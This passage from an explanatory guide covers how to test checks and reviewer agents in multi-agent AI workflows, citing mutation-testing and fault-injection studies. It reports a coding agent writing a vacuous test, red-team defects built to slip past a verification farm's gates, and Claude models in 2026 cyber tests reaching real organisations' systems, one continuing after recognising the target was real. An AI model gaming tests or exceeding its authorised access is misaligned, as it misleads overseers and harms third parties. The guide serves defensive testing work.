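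| Mutant | Total it returns | Test that asserts nothing | Test that the total is above zero | Test that the total is £350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the duplicates | £600 | Survives | Survives | Caught |
| Subtracts orders instead of adding them | −£350 | Survives | Caught | Caught |
| Returns zero without reading the orders | £0 | Survives | Caught | Caught |
| Reads a column that doesn't exist | None, it crashes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
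| **Mutation score** | | **1 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

The test that asserts nothing can fail only if the program crashes. But all three tests pass on the original program and run 100% of its lines, so a gate that checked only for passing and line coverage couldn't distinguish between them.

Agents do write tests like this. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes a case in which GPT-5.4 had to test a function that handles incoming mail. It chose a mailbox with two messages the program had already seen, then asserted that the function returned zero and left both in place. The test still passed when the benchmark replaced the whole function with a line that returns zero, because that line also leaves the messages in place. The benchmark's own solution used messages that the function had to mark as read, move or delete.

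People write vacuous tests about as often as agents do. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), 14% of the human tests were vacuous, compared with between 8% and 14% of the agents' tests. Average mutation scores were 75% for Claude's tests, 65% for Cursor's, 55% for Codex's and 57% for human ones. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, although AI agents did the scoring. A bigger concern is that a single agent may write both the code and the tests, then judge whether the tests are good enough. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes deliberate breakage as especially important in that situation.

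### Rejections that nothing tests

In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) mutated the code of a gate, a program he wrote that checks bundles of evidence before their claims go into a public registry. He deleted, one at a time, the 112 statements at which the program could reject a bundle, and ran all the tests after each deletion. Every test still passed for 75 of the 112 deletions. The 16 faulty bundles he kept to prove that the program could reject bad evidence revealed only 10 of the deletions on their own.

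He then compared two ways to improve the tests. When he fixed the four defects he had found by hand and added tests for each, the score went from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119, but the tests still caught only 37 of the original 112. Writing a test for each untested rejection raised the score to 112 of 119. Hill acknowledges that the larger gain is partly guaranteed, because he wrote those tests to catch those deletions. The smaller gain is more informative because it suggests that a team that only adds a test after each incident may leave most of its gate untested for years.

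All these figures come from one author's measurements of his own program. He also describes seven occasions when his measuring tools reported success without measuring anything. One tool gave a perfect score because the tests were already failing before he deleted anything, so every deletion appeared to have been caught. A tester can avoid this by first running the tests on the unaltered gate and continuing only if they all pass.

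Like any detection rate, a mutation score should be read alongside results on control cases. On *VerifierBench*, where 19 models wrote automatic checks for other agents' tasks, the checks rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a check whose list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so the check rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested the check on a solution without the lookup and never confirmed that any complete solution passed. Testers should therefore use control cases that complete the task in several different ways.

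The benchmark's builders also audited the existing checks they had planned to use as the answer key. They dropped 35 tasks because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### Where a surviving fault stops

A fault becomes visible only if a test runs the faulty code, the code computes something different as a result, and the difference reaches something that a check examines. When a fault survives, the remedy depends on which of these steps failed, so a team can't decide what to fix from a list of survivors alone.

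Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, studied a suite of checks for a chat interface that handles several agent sessions at once. The interface rebuilds each conversation from events that can arrive late, twice or out of order. Teams usually validate such a suite by confirming that a version of the software they believe is correct passes and one they believe is broken fails. The suite met this standard, since the correct version passed all 11 checks and a version with six built-in faults failed eight.

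However, when Xu and Tao removed only the step that discards repeated events, all 11 checks still passed, including two that were supposed to test for repeats. In the test inputs, a separate rule about the order of events also discarded the repeats, so removing the step made no difference. The version with six faults had hidden this weakness, because its other faults were enough to make the suite fail.

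They added a twelfth check for the fault and froze the suite. An outside reader, who knew the titles of the checks but hadn't seen the test inputs, then specified ten more mutants, and the suite caught five. The reader was trying to get faults past the suite, so 50% is not an estimate of the share of ordinary faults it would catch.

To find out why the other five survived, Xu and Tao ran each test on the correct and altered versions side by side and recorded where the two first differed.

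| Surviving mutant | Where the fault stopped | What the test inputs lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores capital letters when it compares session names | It never changed a result | Two names that differ only in capitals |
| Lets an update with the same version number undo a finished status | It never changed a result | An update with an equal version number |
| Lets an acknowledgement overwrite a more detailed status | It never changed a result | An acknowledgement that arrives after the event it confirms |
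| Remembers only the last event for spotting repeats | It changed the internal record but nothing visible | A repeat with another event in between |
| Spots repeats only among events about messages | It changed the internal record but nothing visible | A repeated event of another type |

Three of the faults never changed a result, so stricter assertions could not have caught them, and the tests needed new inputs. For the other two, the team could add inputs or let the checks examine the internal record.

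The exact test in the sales example has a similar weakness. A mutant that drops a duplicate only when it directly follows the original still returns £350, because the two £250 rows in the test data are next to each other. No assertion about that total can catch the mutant, but moving the £100 order between the two £250 rows would expose it.

Before writing any new inputs, Xu and Tao listed seven ways in which inputs could differ, recorded which five the tests didn't cover, and predicted which surviving mutant each gap explained. They then added one input for each gap and reused the existing assertions. All five surviving mutants failed the predicted checks, and the correct version still passed everything. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, since the predictions came first. But the repaired suite may still miss other faults. The ten mutants it catches include the five that guided the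 repair, and Xu and Tao say they would need new mutants to measure how well it works.

They also found that sorting checks by kind of fault was a poor guide to what the suite could catch. One of the mutants that mishandled repeats was caught only by a check on whether different update routes agree. So even if a team has a check for every kind of fault on its list, it has not shown that those checks would catch the faults.

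### Checks that compare a run with itself

The automatic check in the sales workflow misses the double counting because it compares the report only with itself. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had to deal with the same weakness when building a benchmark of long tasks for agents that operate desktop applications.

Each long task joined shorter ones, so that a result from one became an input to the next. A language model had written verifiers, small automatic checks, for the short tasks. Of 135 final verifiers, 76 referred only to values the run itself computed, so a run with one early error could pass them if its later arithmetic was correct.

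To fix this, Hu and colleagues anchored the verifiers to known correct values. They executed each task correctly once and stored every intermediate value. They then replaced the intermediate values in each verifier with the stored ones, so that only the final results came from the run under test. Suppose a verifier in the sales workflow checks the reported revenue growth against the figures for both weeks. Revenue rose 10%, from £10,000 last week to £11,000 this week, but a planted error changes last week's figure to £8,000, so the report gives growth of 37.5%. An unanchored verifier recalculates 37.5% from the wrong figure and passes the report, while an anchored one calculates 10% from the stored figures and fails it.

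Hu and colleagues tested the verifiers by changing one value at a time, such as moving a date or leaving out a fee, and letting the rest of the task run on the wrong value. They counted a change, or mutation, as caught if a verifier failed or if the final outputs or stored data differed from those of the correct run. Over 17,857 mutation runs on 417 candidate tasks, the median catch rate per task was 64%, and 327 tasks met the requirement of catching at least half. When they left out both the anchoring and the comparison with the correct run, the median fell to zero and three tasks met the requirement. Because they removed the two together, the drop doesn't show how much the anchoring contributes alone.

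The breakdown of the runs suggests that the comparison did much of the work:

| What happened to the mutation | Runs |
|---|---|
| A verifier partway through the task caught it | 4,711 |
| The final verifier caught it | 823 |
| Only the comparison with the correct run caught it | 6,394 |
| Nothing caught it | 5,929 |

Even with anchoring, the verifiers missed 6,394 errors that changed the result. Another 5,929 mutations escaped altogether, but many were probably harmless, much like equivalent mutants, because by the definition of a catch they left the final outputs and stored data correct. Excluding these 5,929, the verifiers caught 5,534 of 11,928 mutations, or 46%. This measures the verifiers better than the 64%, which also depends on how often a wrong value affects the result.

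A benchmark can store the correct values because its tasks never change, but nobody has the correct sales figures in advance on an ordinary Monday. The company can still base its check on something the worker didn't produce, such as a northern total that separate code calculates from the orders.

### Rules about what agents may do

Some gates are rules on what an agent may do, with no check on its finished work. In the airline workflow that Kahani and Bagherzadeh altered, one such rule forbids the agent that answers common questions to change a seat. They made 14 kinds of change to workflows, in four groups:

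- **Handovers between agents:** remove one, reverse it, send it to the wrong agent or add one that shouldn't exist.
- **Tools:** take a tool away from an agent, replace it with another, rename it or make it fail.
- **Restrictions:** allow a forbidden tool, delete the restriction, or forbid a tool that the agent needs.
- **Agents:** remove one, swap the instructions of two, or delete an agent's instructions.

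They wanted to know how many of these changes typical tests would catch. People often judge such tests by coverage. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, defines coverage by whether the tests exercise each agent, handover, permitted tool and forbidden tool. In the mutation study, they compared a full set of tests, one for each of these elements, with three smaller sets meant to resemble common practice.

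| Set of tests | Caught a change in handovers or tool use | Caught a forbidden tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick tests, for agents within two handovers of the start | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| Random tenth of the full set | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| End-to-end tests, which try to reach every agent and use one tool of each | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| Full set | 100% | 100% |

The end-to-end tests targeted every agent in every workflow but missed nearly half of the changes. Running an agent is not enough to test the rules that apply to it. If customers only ask the question-answering agent questions, it will usually behave the same with or without the rule about seats. A test of the rule must ask the agent to change a seat and confirm that the seat didn't change. Tests of whether a workflow does its job rarely include such a request, because no customer needs it to succeed.

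The full set was bound to get a perfect score because Kahani and Bagherzadeh scored only those mutants that at least one relevant test in the set had detected. The study therefore can't show how many faults complete coverage would miss. It may miss some, because 74 of the 1,084 mutants caused no reliable change in the outcome or the sequence of steps in any relevant test. Those mutants may have been harmless, or the tests may have been too weak to expose them.

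The smaller sets caught deleted restrictions least often, at 19% to 28%. The paper attributes this to the deletion giving an agent more freedom without breaking anything. But in the experiment, deleting a restriction did not make the forbidden tool available, so the agent could not call it. Changing a forbidden tool to a permitted one was more serious, and the smaller sets caught 49% to 62% of those mutants. All of the results come from one model, GPT-4.1 mini, and other models may attempt forbidden actions more or less often.

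### A proven checker and the rules around it

The strongest automatic checks come with a mathematical proof, but even these are part of a process that people or agents have to follow. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, planted defects in both the checks and the process of a "verification farm", a system in which AI agents write all the code and no person reviews it.

The farm relies on solvers, which are programs that answer questions such as whether any attack on a system exists. Anyone can test a reported attack by trying it, but a negative answer leaves nothing to try, so the farm accepts one only with a certificate, a step-by-step argument that a small checker can verify. Each checker has a proof that it accepts only true claims, provided that its specification is right. Ordinary code enforces the rules around the checkers, such as those that forbid agents to alter a specification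 after its review or hide a step that skips verification.

Philipp had already tried ordinary mutation testing on the proven code. Verification failed, as it should, for 396 of 492 mutants. The 96 survivors show why a mutation score needs interpretation. An agent classified 32 as changes that only made a checker stricter and 10 as equivalent to the original. Five were in the code that reports the verdict. Together with six mutants that the researchers wrote by hand, they showed that a checker could reach the right verdict but report the wrong one. Philipp extended the proof to cover that step, and verification then caught all 23 mutants of it. Agents had also written tests for one unproven component, which reads the solver's questions. Those tests missed 15 of the 18 mutants aimed at it, including three that could have led the farm to accept a false answer. The farm now has 101 more tests,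 which catch all 18.

For the red-team evaluation, Philipp first instructed agents to deceive the gates, but the models' safety guardrails blocked or halted the work. He then sent each defect in a fixed catalogue of 61 planted defects through the farm's real gates. Evidence from outside the component under attack established that the defects were real. For example, an independent solver confirmed that the certificates supported false claims.

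| Kind of planted defect | Planted | Got through before the fixes | Got through after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | – |
| Error in translating a program into a question for the solver | 39 | 0 | – |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden step that skips verification | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict from the trusted output code | 3 | 3 | 0 |

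The farm accepted none of the five false certificates, and its translation validator stopped all 39 translation errors, but 14 of the 17 defects aimed at the surrounding rules got through. The proof covers every possible certificate, so the certificate test mainly confirms that the program in use behaves as the proof requires. Five certificates would be far too few to establish a low error rate for a reviewer agent.

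Philipp identified six gaps from the 14 defects and a further search of the farm's procedures. In three, a rule covered only some of the ways to make a forbidden change. In the other three, the farm had no rule. Nothing checked for empty tests, fixed the contents of the trusted output code, or required agents to run the translation validator. The validator was sound, but agents had been running it only because their instructions told them to, and it had never covered one of the three checkers.

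The fixes widened the incomplete rules and added the missing ones. The farm now refuses a change to a checker unless a validation report for that exact version shows that everything passed. A new check looks for seven forms of empty test. It raised no alarms on the control cases, which were legitimate tests and the farm's existing code. It can't detect a test that makes a real assertion but never runs the code at risk, so a reviewer still has to look for those.

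When Philipp reran the catalogue, the gates stopped every defect. He cautions that this shows only that the fixes stop the defects they were written for, not that they would stop the next variant. For example, after the first fix to the output code, a reviewer from outside the farm wrote two new variants of the defect, and both got through until a second fix stopped them.

Proving a checker correct also has limits. The specification for one kind of certificate requires that every accepted claim be true, but it doesn't require the checker to accept valid certificates. A checker that rejected sound work could still meet that specification, so the farm needs control cases as much as the sales workflow does. A specification can also be too weak to rule anything out. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) tests for this by mutating specifications, in some cases so that they are always true,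 and accepts a specification only if the verifier rejects every mutant.

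## How much does the gate's place in the workflow matter?

The reviewer agent in the sales workflow can catch the double counting only because it receives the worker's log. How much evidence reaches a gate depends on where the gate is and how the agents pass work to one another.

Suppose the north had 50 orders worth a total of £10,000, and five of them, worth £1,000 in all, appear twice in the database. The query returns 55 rows totalling £11,000. Anyone who reads the rows can find the five repeated order numbers.

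In a chain, each agent receives only what the agent before it produced. One agent fetches the rows, another adds them up, another writes the commentary, and the reviewer agent reads the finished page. The repeated order numbers disappear when the second agent adds 55 rows into one figure. Nothing on the page contradicts £11,000, so even a perfect reviewer would approve the page. The same reviewer could catch the error if it were placed straight after the query. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that an error gains authority each time an agent relays it, and discusses planting faults at the points where one agent delegates to another.

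In a loop with feedback, the reviewer can send work back, and it could ask the agent that added up the orders how many it counted. That agent may still have the rows. But nothing on the page gives the reviewer a reason to ask, so its instructions would have to require the question. If the loop only returns the page to the agent that wrote it, the two can keep exchanging drafts without either seeing any orders.

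In a hierarchy, a supervisor can give the same job to two workers and compare the results. If one worker forgets to remove the duplicates, the supervisor receives £11,000 and £10,000 and knows that something is wrong without reading any rows. But if the supervisor's plan left out that step, both workers return £11,000, and their agreement makes the wrong figure look more reliable.

### Chains, flat groups and hierarchies

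*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025) is an early comparison of layouts. The researchers put one faulty agent at a time into six multi-agent systems: two linear, two flat (the agents talk to one another as equals) and two hierarchical. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now several generations old, and worked on code, arithmetic puzzles, translation and text evaluation.

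They made agents faulty in two ways. AutoTransform has a language model rewrite an agent's role description, so that the agent still does its job but adds errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and puts errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines. AutoInject controls the number of errors, whereas an agent altered by AutoTransform sometimes makes none.

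On average, the hierarchical systems lost 5.5 points out of 100, the flat ones 10.5 and the linear ones 23.7. The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question, like the supervisor with two totals.

The size of the gap is less certain. The systems also differ in their roles, prompts and number of agents. One linear system and one flat system did only the coding task, where losses were largest (22.6 points, against 4.7 for translation), while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. This may exaggerate the hierarchy's advantage, depending on how the averages were calculated. The paper's conclusion gives the hierarchy's losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with 5.5.

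Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. A "Challenger" is an addition to each agent's role that lets it dispute what it receives. An "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects it. These are the results on code for Self-collaboration, a linear system with an analyst, a coder and a tester, which solved 76.2% of problems without planted errors:

| Defence | Solved with AutoTransform | Solved with AutoInject |
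|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenger | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 75.0% | 73.8% |

With AutoTransform, the two defences together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4%. With AutoInject, they recovered 93%.

Some planted errors improved the results. In one coding task, an agent noticed the planted error and asked for a correction, which also fixed an older error that nobody had planted. Because a planted error can prompt an extra check, a run with one can score higher than the same run without it. This is another reason not to judge a gate by the final score.

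### Is the chain to blame?

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) argues that the linear systems did badly because no agent in them could correct the code. To test this, the researchers built a chain from the roles in MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company. A product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality assurance (QA) engineer each act once. The researchers instructed the engineer to write subtle bugs. In one version, the QA engineer writes a report that no agent acts on. In the other, the QA engineer can reject the code, and a final agent called the fixer then rewrites it.

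They tested ten open-weight models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The table gives the loss in accuracy from the faulty engineer for the four models with at least nine billion parameters:

| Model | Loss without the fixer | Loss with the fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 27.4 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 20.7 points | 0.6 points |
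| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 53.7 points | 0.6 points |

The smallest models' scores barely fell in either version, because they failed most problems anyway. Larger models were better at writing bugs on request and at finding and repairing them. Huang and colleagues also saw the stronger bug-writing: AutoTransform lowered their systems' scores by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 points with GPT-4o.

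Across the four larger models, the faulty engineer spoiled 212 solutions without the fixer and 19 with it. The QA engineer missed the bug in seven of the 19 and flagged a problem in the other 12. In 11 of those 12, the fixer's code still failed, and in one, the software misread the QA engineer's rejection as an approval. The extra stage did little harm to sound work, changing accuracy by at most 1.2 points with a normal engineer.

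This is good evidence that a chain can work with a correction stage at the end, but the test was favourable. The faulty engineer came directly before the QA engineer, and every agent received the original problem and all earlier messages, so no evidence was lost along the chain. McAllister and colleagues didn't test a faulty architect, whose design the fixer might have relied on, or models above 27 billion parameters.

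Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, give more weight to layout. They planted 15 types of fault in three systems, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. The faults affect an agent's planning, memory, reasoning or use of tools, or else its role description, the user's request or the routing of messages. The robustness score is the share of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solves with one. These are some of the scores for MetaGPT, which works as a chain, and Table-Critic, in which a critic returns faulty answers for another attempt:

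| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44% to 56% | Above 89% |
| A role description that combines conflicting roles | 24% to 32% | 79% to 91% |
| An instruction to trust other agents completely | As low as 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| A contradictory or vague request from the user | At most 14% | 17% to 41% |

The loop did better on every row, but as in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, some of the gap may come from the task, since MetaGPT wrote code while Table-Critic answered questions about tables. Each score is also based on only one run per task.

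The row about trust shows that a loop's gate can stop working without any change in layout. Jia and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low score to its stricter obedience to the planted instruction. The critic was still in place, but it accepted what it received. McAllister and colleagues' stronger models also obeyed a bad instruction more faithfully, but the agents that checked the code had sound instructions of their own. *ACIArena* (2026), a benchmark of 1,356 attack cases on six systems, finds that layout alone is a poor basis for judging robustness because the agents' roles and the way they interact also matter.

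### What the gate can see

*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the layout fixed and varies what each agent can see. Its four-stage chain solves mathematical word problems by extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, computing the answer and formatting it. Each later stage normally receives only the previous stage's output. The researchers planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first stage's output, then gave the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages.

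With Qwen3-14B, the chain solved 21% of 120 problems when the later stages couldn't see the original problem. Showing it to the one stage that received the faulty message raised this to 53%, and showing it to the others too raised it to 60%. The other three models also improved. To rule out longer prompts as the cause, Bu and colleagues replaced some of the problem's words with blanks. Accuracy rose with the share of words left visible, so the gain came from the problem's content.

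They also added an inspector to the faulty chain, either with or without the original problem. The last two columns follow from the differences they report:

| Model | One direct call, no chain | Chain without a fault | Chain with a fault | Inspector without the problem | Inspector with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 57% | 21% | 21% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 69% | 20% | 20% | 78% |
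| Phi-4 | 78% | 83% | 19% | 18% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 42% |

When the inspector wasn't shown the problem, it was useless or harmful. It changed no results with either Qwen model, and when the chain had no fault, it lowered Phi-4's score by 19 points and Llama's by 13. When it was shown the problem, it recovered most of the loss.

However, its accuracy was then close to that of one model solving the problem alone. It had probably redone the work instead of finding the error in the chain. Such a gate is still useful, and a reviewer agent that recalculated the northern total from the orders would work the same way. But it takes about as much work as doing the job twice, and it can only be as good as the model is at the job.

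Bu and colleagues point out that the Inspector in the ICML study received the chat history, which included the problem. The study's 96.4% recovery therefore can't separate the benefit of adding an inspector from the benefit of giving it the problem. The same is true of the QA engineer and fixer in the linear chain.

Letting every agent read all earlier messages only partly solves this, because a shared record preserves only what the agents wrote. Jia and colleagues found that a shared record helped when a later message lost a key fact. MetaGPT, which has such a record, kept over 90% of its tasks, compared with about 67% for Camel, a two-agent system without one. When they planted false facts instead, MetaGPT kept only 23% with DeepSeek-V3 and 45% with GPT-5. In Bu and colleagues' chain, the error was in the first message, so passing on the history also passed on the error. Restoring the original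 problem still raised accuracy for all four models. Likewise, if the first message wrongly gave the north £11,000, a sales reviewer with a complete record of the agents' conversation would still need the orders to catch the error.

Bu and colleagues used small models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, on problems with a single numerical answer. Their inspector comparison was exploratory. A stronger model might notice an implausible figure without seeing the problem, but it couldn't notice an error that leaves the figure plausible.

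### Errors that reach every agent

A gate can also fail because its own source is wrong. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in six workflows: a chain, a vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh of widely interconnected agents. Three Qwen models answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The error went either into one agent's input or into the input all the agents shared.

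Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points on average, depending on the model, when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when the error was in the shared input. Layout mattered a great deal when the input was shared. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh and from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

Yu and colleagues' workflows lost 2 to 4 points to one misled agent, far less than the 24 points that Huang and colleagues' linear systems lost to one faulty agent, but the two experiments planted different failures. Yu and colleagues gave an agent a false fact, which it could reject, and the other agents still had clean inputs. Huang and colleagues made the agent's own output wrong, and in the linear systems that agent wrote the code. Yu and colleagues' workflows also had less accuracy to lose, since the two described above answered only about a third of the questions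 correctly even without planted errors.

The result in the bottom row of the MAS-FIRE table has the same cause as the large losses here. Jia and colleagues altered the user's request before any agent saw it, so Table-Critic's critic compared each answer with a request that was already wrong. Planting a failure in a shared source tests a gate fairly only if the gate has another source to compare it with.

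### Finding the agent to repair

A gate at the end of a workflow may reject a bad report without showing which agent caused the error. The agent whose work declined most isn't necessarily the source, because later agents can magnify an error they inherited. Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, is meant to separate the decline an agent causes from the decline it inherits. It compares a faulty run with a clean one, scores how much each agent's work declined, and subtracts the amount expected from the decline in earlier agents' work. The agent with the largest remainder is the suspected source.

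Suppose the planner's score falls by 0.5 and the worker's by 0.6, and earlier runs show that the worker's score usually falls by 1.1 times as much as the planner's. The planner's decline then accounts for 0.55 of the worker's 0.6, leaving 0.05 unexplained. Nothing comes before the planner in the workflow, so its full 0.5 is unexplained. The planner is therefore the suspect, even though the worker's score fell more.

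Yu and colleagues tested this by disabling an agent chosen in advance. REPA located it in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for picking the agent with the largest decline. In a separate experiment, they disabled agents in all six workflows, which reduced accuracy to about 17%. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent that REPA selected raised accuracy to about 31%, compared with 32% for the healthy workflows. The researchers already had those instructions, so the experiment tests the diagnosis but not the ability to write a repair.

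A tester can use the same three conditions to decide where a gate belongs. The tester plants the same failures with the reviewer in its usual place, with the reviewer switched off, and with the reviewer moved to just after the query, then compares how many bad reports get through.

### Adding a second gate

If one gate misses too many failures, adding a second helps only to the extent that it catches the ones the first missed.

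Let *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> be the gates' miss rates. For each planted failure, let *X*<sub>1</sub> be 1 if gate 1 misses it and 0 if gate 1 catches it, and define *X*<sub>2</sub> in the same way for gate 2. The product *X*<sub>1</sub>*X*<sub>2</sub> is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation *r* times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 with probability *m* and otherwise 0 is √(*m*(1 − *m*)). The joint miss rate is therefore

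*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *r*√(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)*m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)).

If each gate misses 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09*r*. The table also gives the false rejection rate when both gates must approve, assuming each rejects 20% of sound reports and these rejections have the same correlation.

| Correlation | Failures that both miss | Share of gate 1's misses that gate 2 catches | Sound reports that at least one rejects |
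|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 28% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 20% |

A second reviewer that uses the same model, instructions and documents as the first probably belongs nearer the bottom of the table than the top, because models share blind spots. At a correlation of 0.5, it leaves more than five times as many misses as an independent reviewer. If a miss again costs £1,000 and a false rejection £20, and one report in ten is bad, the second reviewer at that correlation saves £4,500 in misses per 1,000 reports and adds £1,440 in false rejections. If one in a hundred is bad, it saves £450 and adds £1,584, before the cost of running it.

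McAllister and colleagues found that the QA engineer caught most of the bugs even though it used the same model as the faulty engineer. But the faulty engineer wrote those bugs on instruction, so the model probably knew what the correct code looked like. When a model misunderstands a task, another copy of it is more likely to make the same mistake.

Reviewers can also miss the same failures because they receive the same documents. Suppose 5% of failures leave no evidence in anything the reviewers see, and each reviewer independently misses 5.3% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses about 10% of all failures, and both miss about 5.3%, almost as many as at a correlation of 0.5. Giving the second reviewer the order rows would help with the failures that leave no evidence in the shared documents, but using a model from another company would not.

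The tester can estimate the correlation by sending the same planted failures through both gates. In the earlier comparison of gates A and B, A missed four of 50 failures, B missed 11, and both missed three. If the gates were independent, both would have missed about one, and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.38. Three shared misses are too few for a precise estimate, but the tester can read all three. If the reviewers had the evidence and overlooked it, a different model may help. If neither had it, the company should move one of the gates or give it another source of evidence.

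## How can the tests be run safely and kept current?

A company that moves a gate or adds a second one has to test the workflow again, and every test creates bad work on purpose. If the tester plants an error in an ordinary Monday run and the reviewer agent misses it, the sales director gets a wrong report. An error planted in the orders database could also stay there after the test and spoil the next week's figures.

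### Keeping planted failures out of real work

Four precautions cover most of the risk:

1. Use an isolated copy of the workflow. It needs the same models, instructions and gates as the live one, but its own database, folders and agent memory. Its last step saves the report to a test folder instead of sending it to the sales director.

2. Keep a ledger of every planted item. Before planting anything, the tester writes down where the item goes, what it replaces and what the correct value is, and afterwards adds when it came out and who checked. The agents must not be able to read the ledger.

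3. Remove live credentials and outside connections. The worker in the copy should have no password for the real orders database and no route to the internet except to its model's provider. An interceptor can feed it stored tool responses, so it rarely needs the real tools.

4. Verify the restoration. The tester compares every file, table, instruction and permission with a snapshot from before the test, then sends a control case through. Deleting the copy and rebuilding it from the snapshot is safer than undoing changes by hand.

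The team must also be able to identify a planted error that escapes, even though a fair one carries no visible mark. The tester can store a hash of each faulty file (a short code computed from the file's contents) in the ledger and block any file with the same hash from leaving the company. The hash changes if an agent edits the file, so searching for the wrong figures is also worthwhile.

*Pipeline Verification*, a page from a software project built on the website system Drupal, describes a small test of this kind. In a throwaway branch, a temporary separate copy of the code, the developers planted a fault that left a settings page open to everyone. The reviewer agent blocked it, then approved the corrected version. The developers were adding the corrected page to the project through their normal process, not from the test branch, so nothing else from the test could come with it.

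An isolated copy works less well for testing a human approver, who may notice that the reports aren't real. If the team has to plant failures among real reports, it needs a hold after the approval step to stop every item in the ledger, whatever the approver decides.

### When isolation fails

A test environment can be less isolated than its operators think, as two AI laboratories found in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

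The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the environment was connected to the internet by mistake, according to eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured* (2026).

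The models could not be relied on to stop by themselves. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that one stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but another carried on after recognising this. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic hadn't either, although the earliest incident was in April. It started reading the records on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

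These models had instructions to break into things, so the rate of six runs in 141,006 is a poor guide to how often an agent that writes sales reports would reach outside its copy. But the same set-up mistake could let a worker overwrite a real table or email a planted figure to a customer. Before planting anything, the tester should try to reach an outside address and the live database from inside the copy, and confirm that both attempts fail. The tester should also read the record of tool calls after each test, even if nobody has complained.

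### When to repeat a test

A detection rate applies to the version of the workflow that the team tested, so the team should repeat at least part of the test whenever it changes a model, an instruction, a tool or a permission.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model for the reviewer agent | It may miss different errors and reject different sound work | All planted failures and control cases |
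| New model for the worker | It may make errors that nobody has planted | A sample of its real drafts, then new planted failures based on them |
| New instructions for the reviewer agent | Stricter or more lenient wording moves both error rates | All planted failures and control cases |
| New tool | It can fail in new ways, or bring in data that no gate checks | Faults in that tool's results, loud and silent |
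| New permission | An agent can now do something that a rule used to prevent | Requests for each action that is still forbidden |

The team won't always know about a change. Bhardwaj gives the example of a support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday because the provider updated the model without telling anyone. A short test on a fixed schedule would catch a drop that large.

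### Regression tests when results vary

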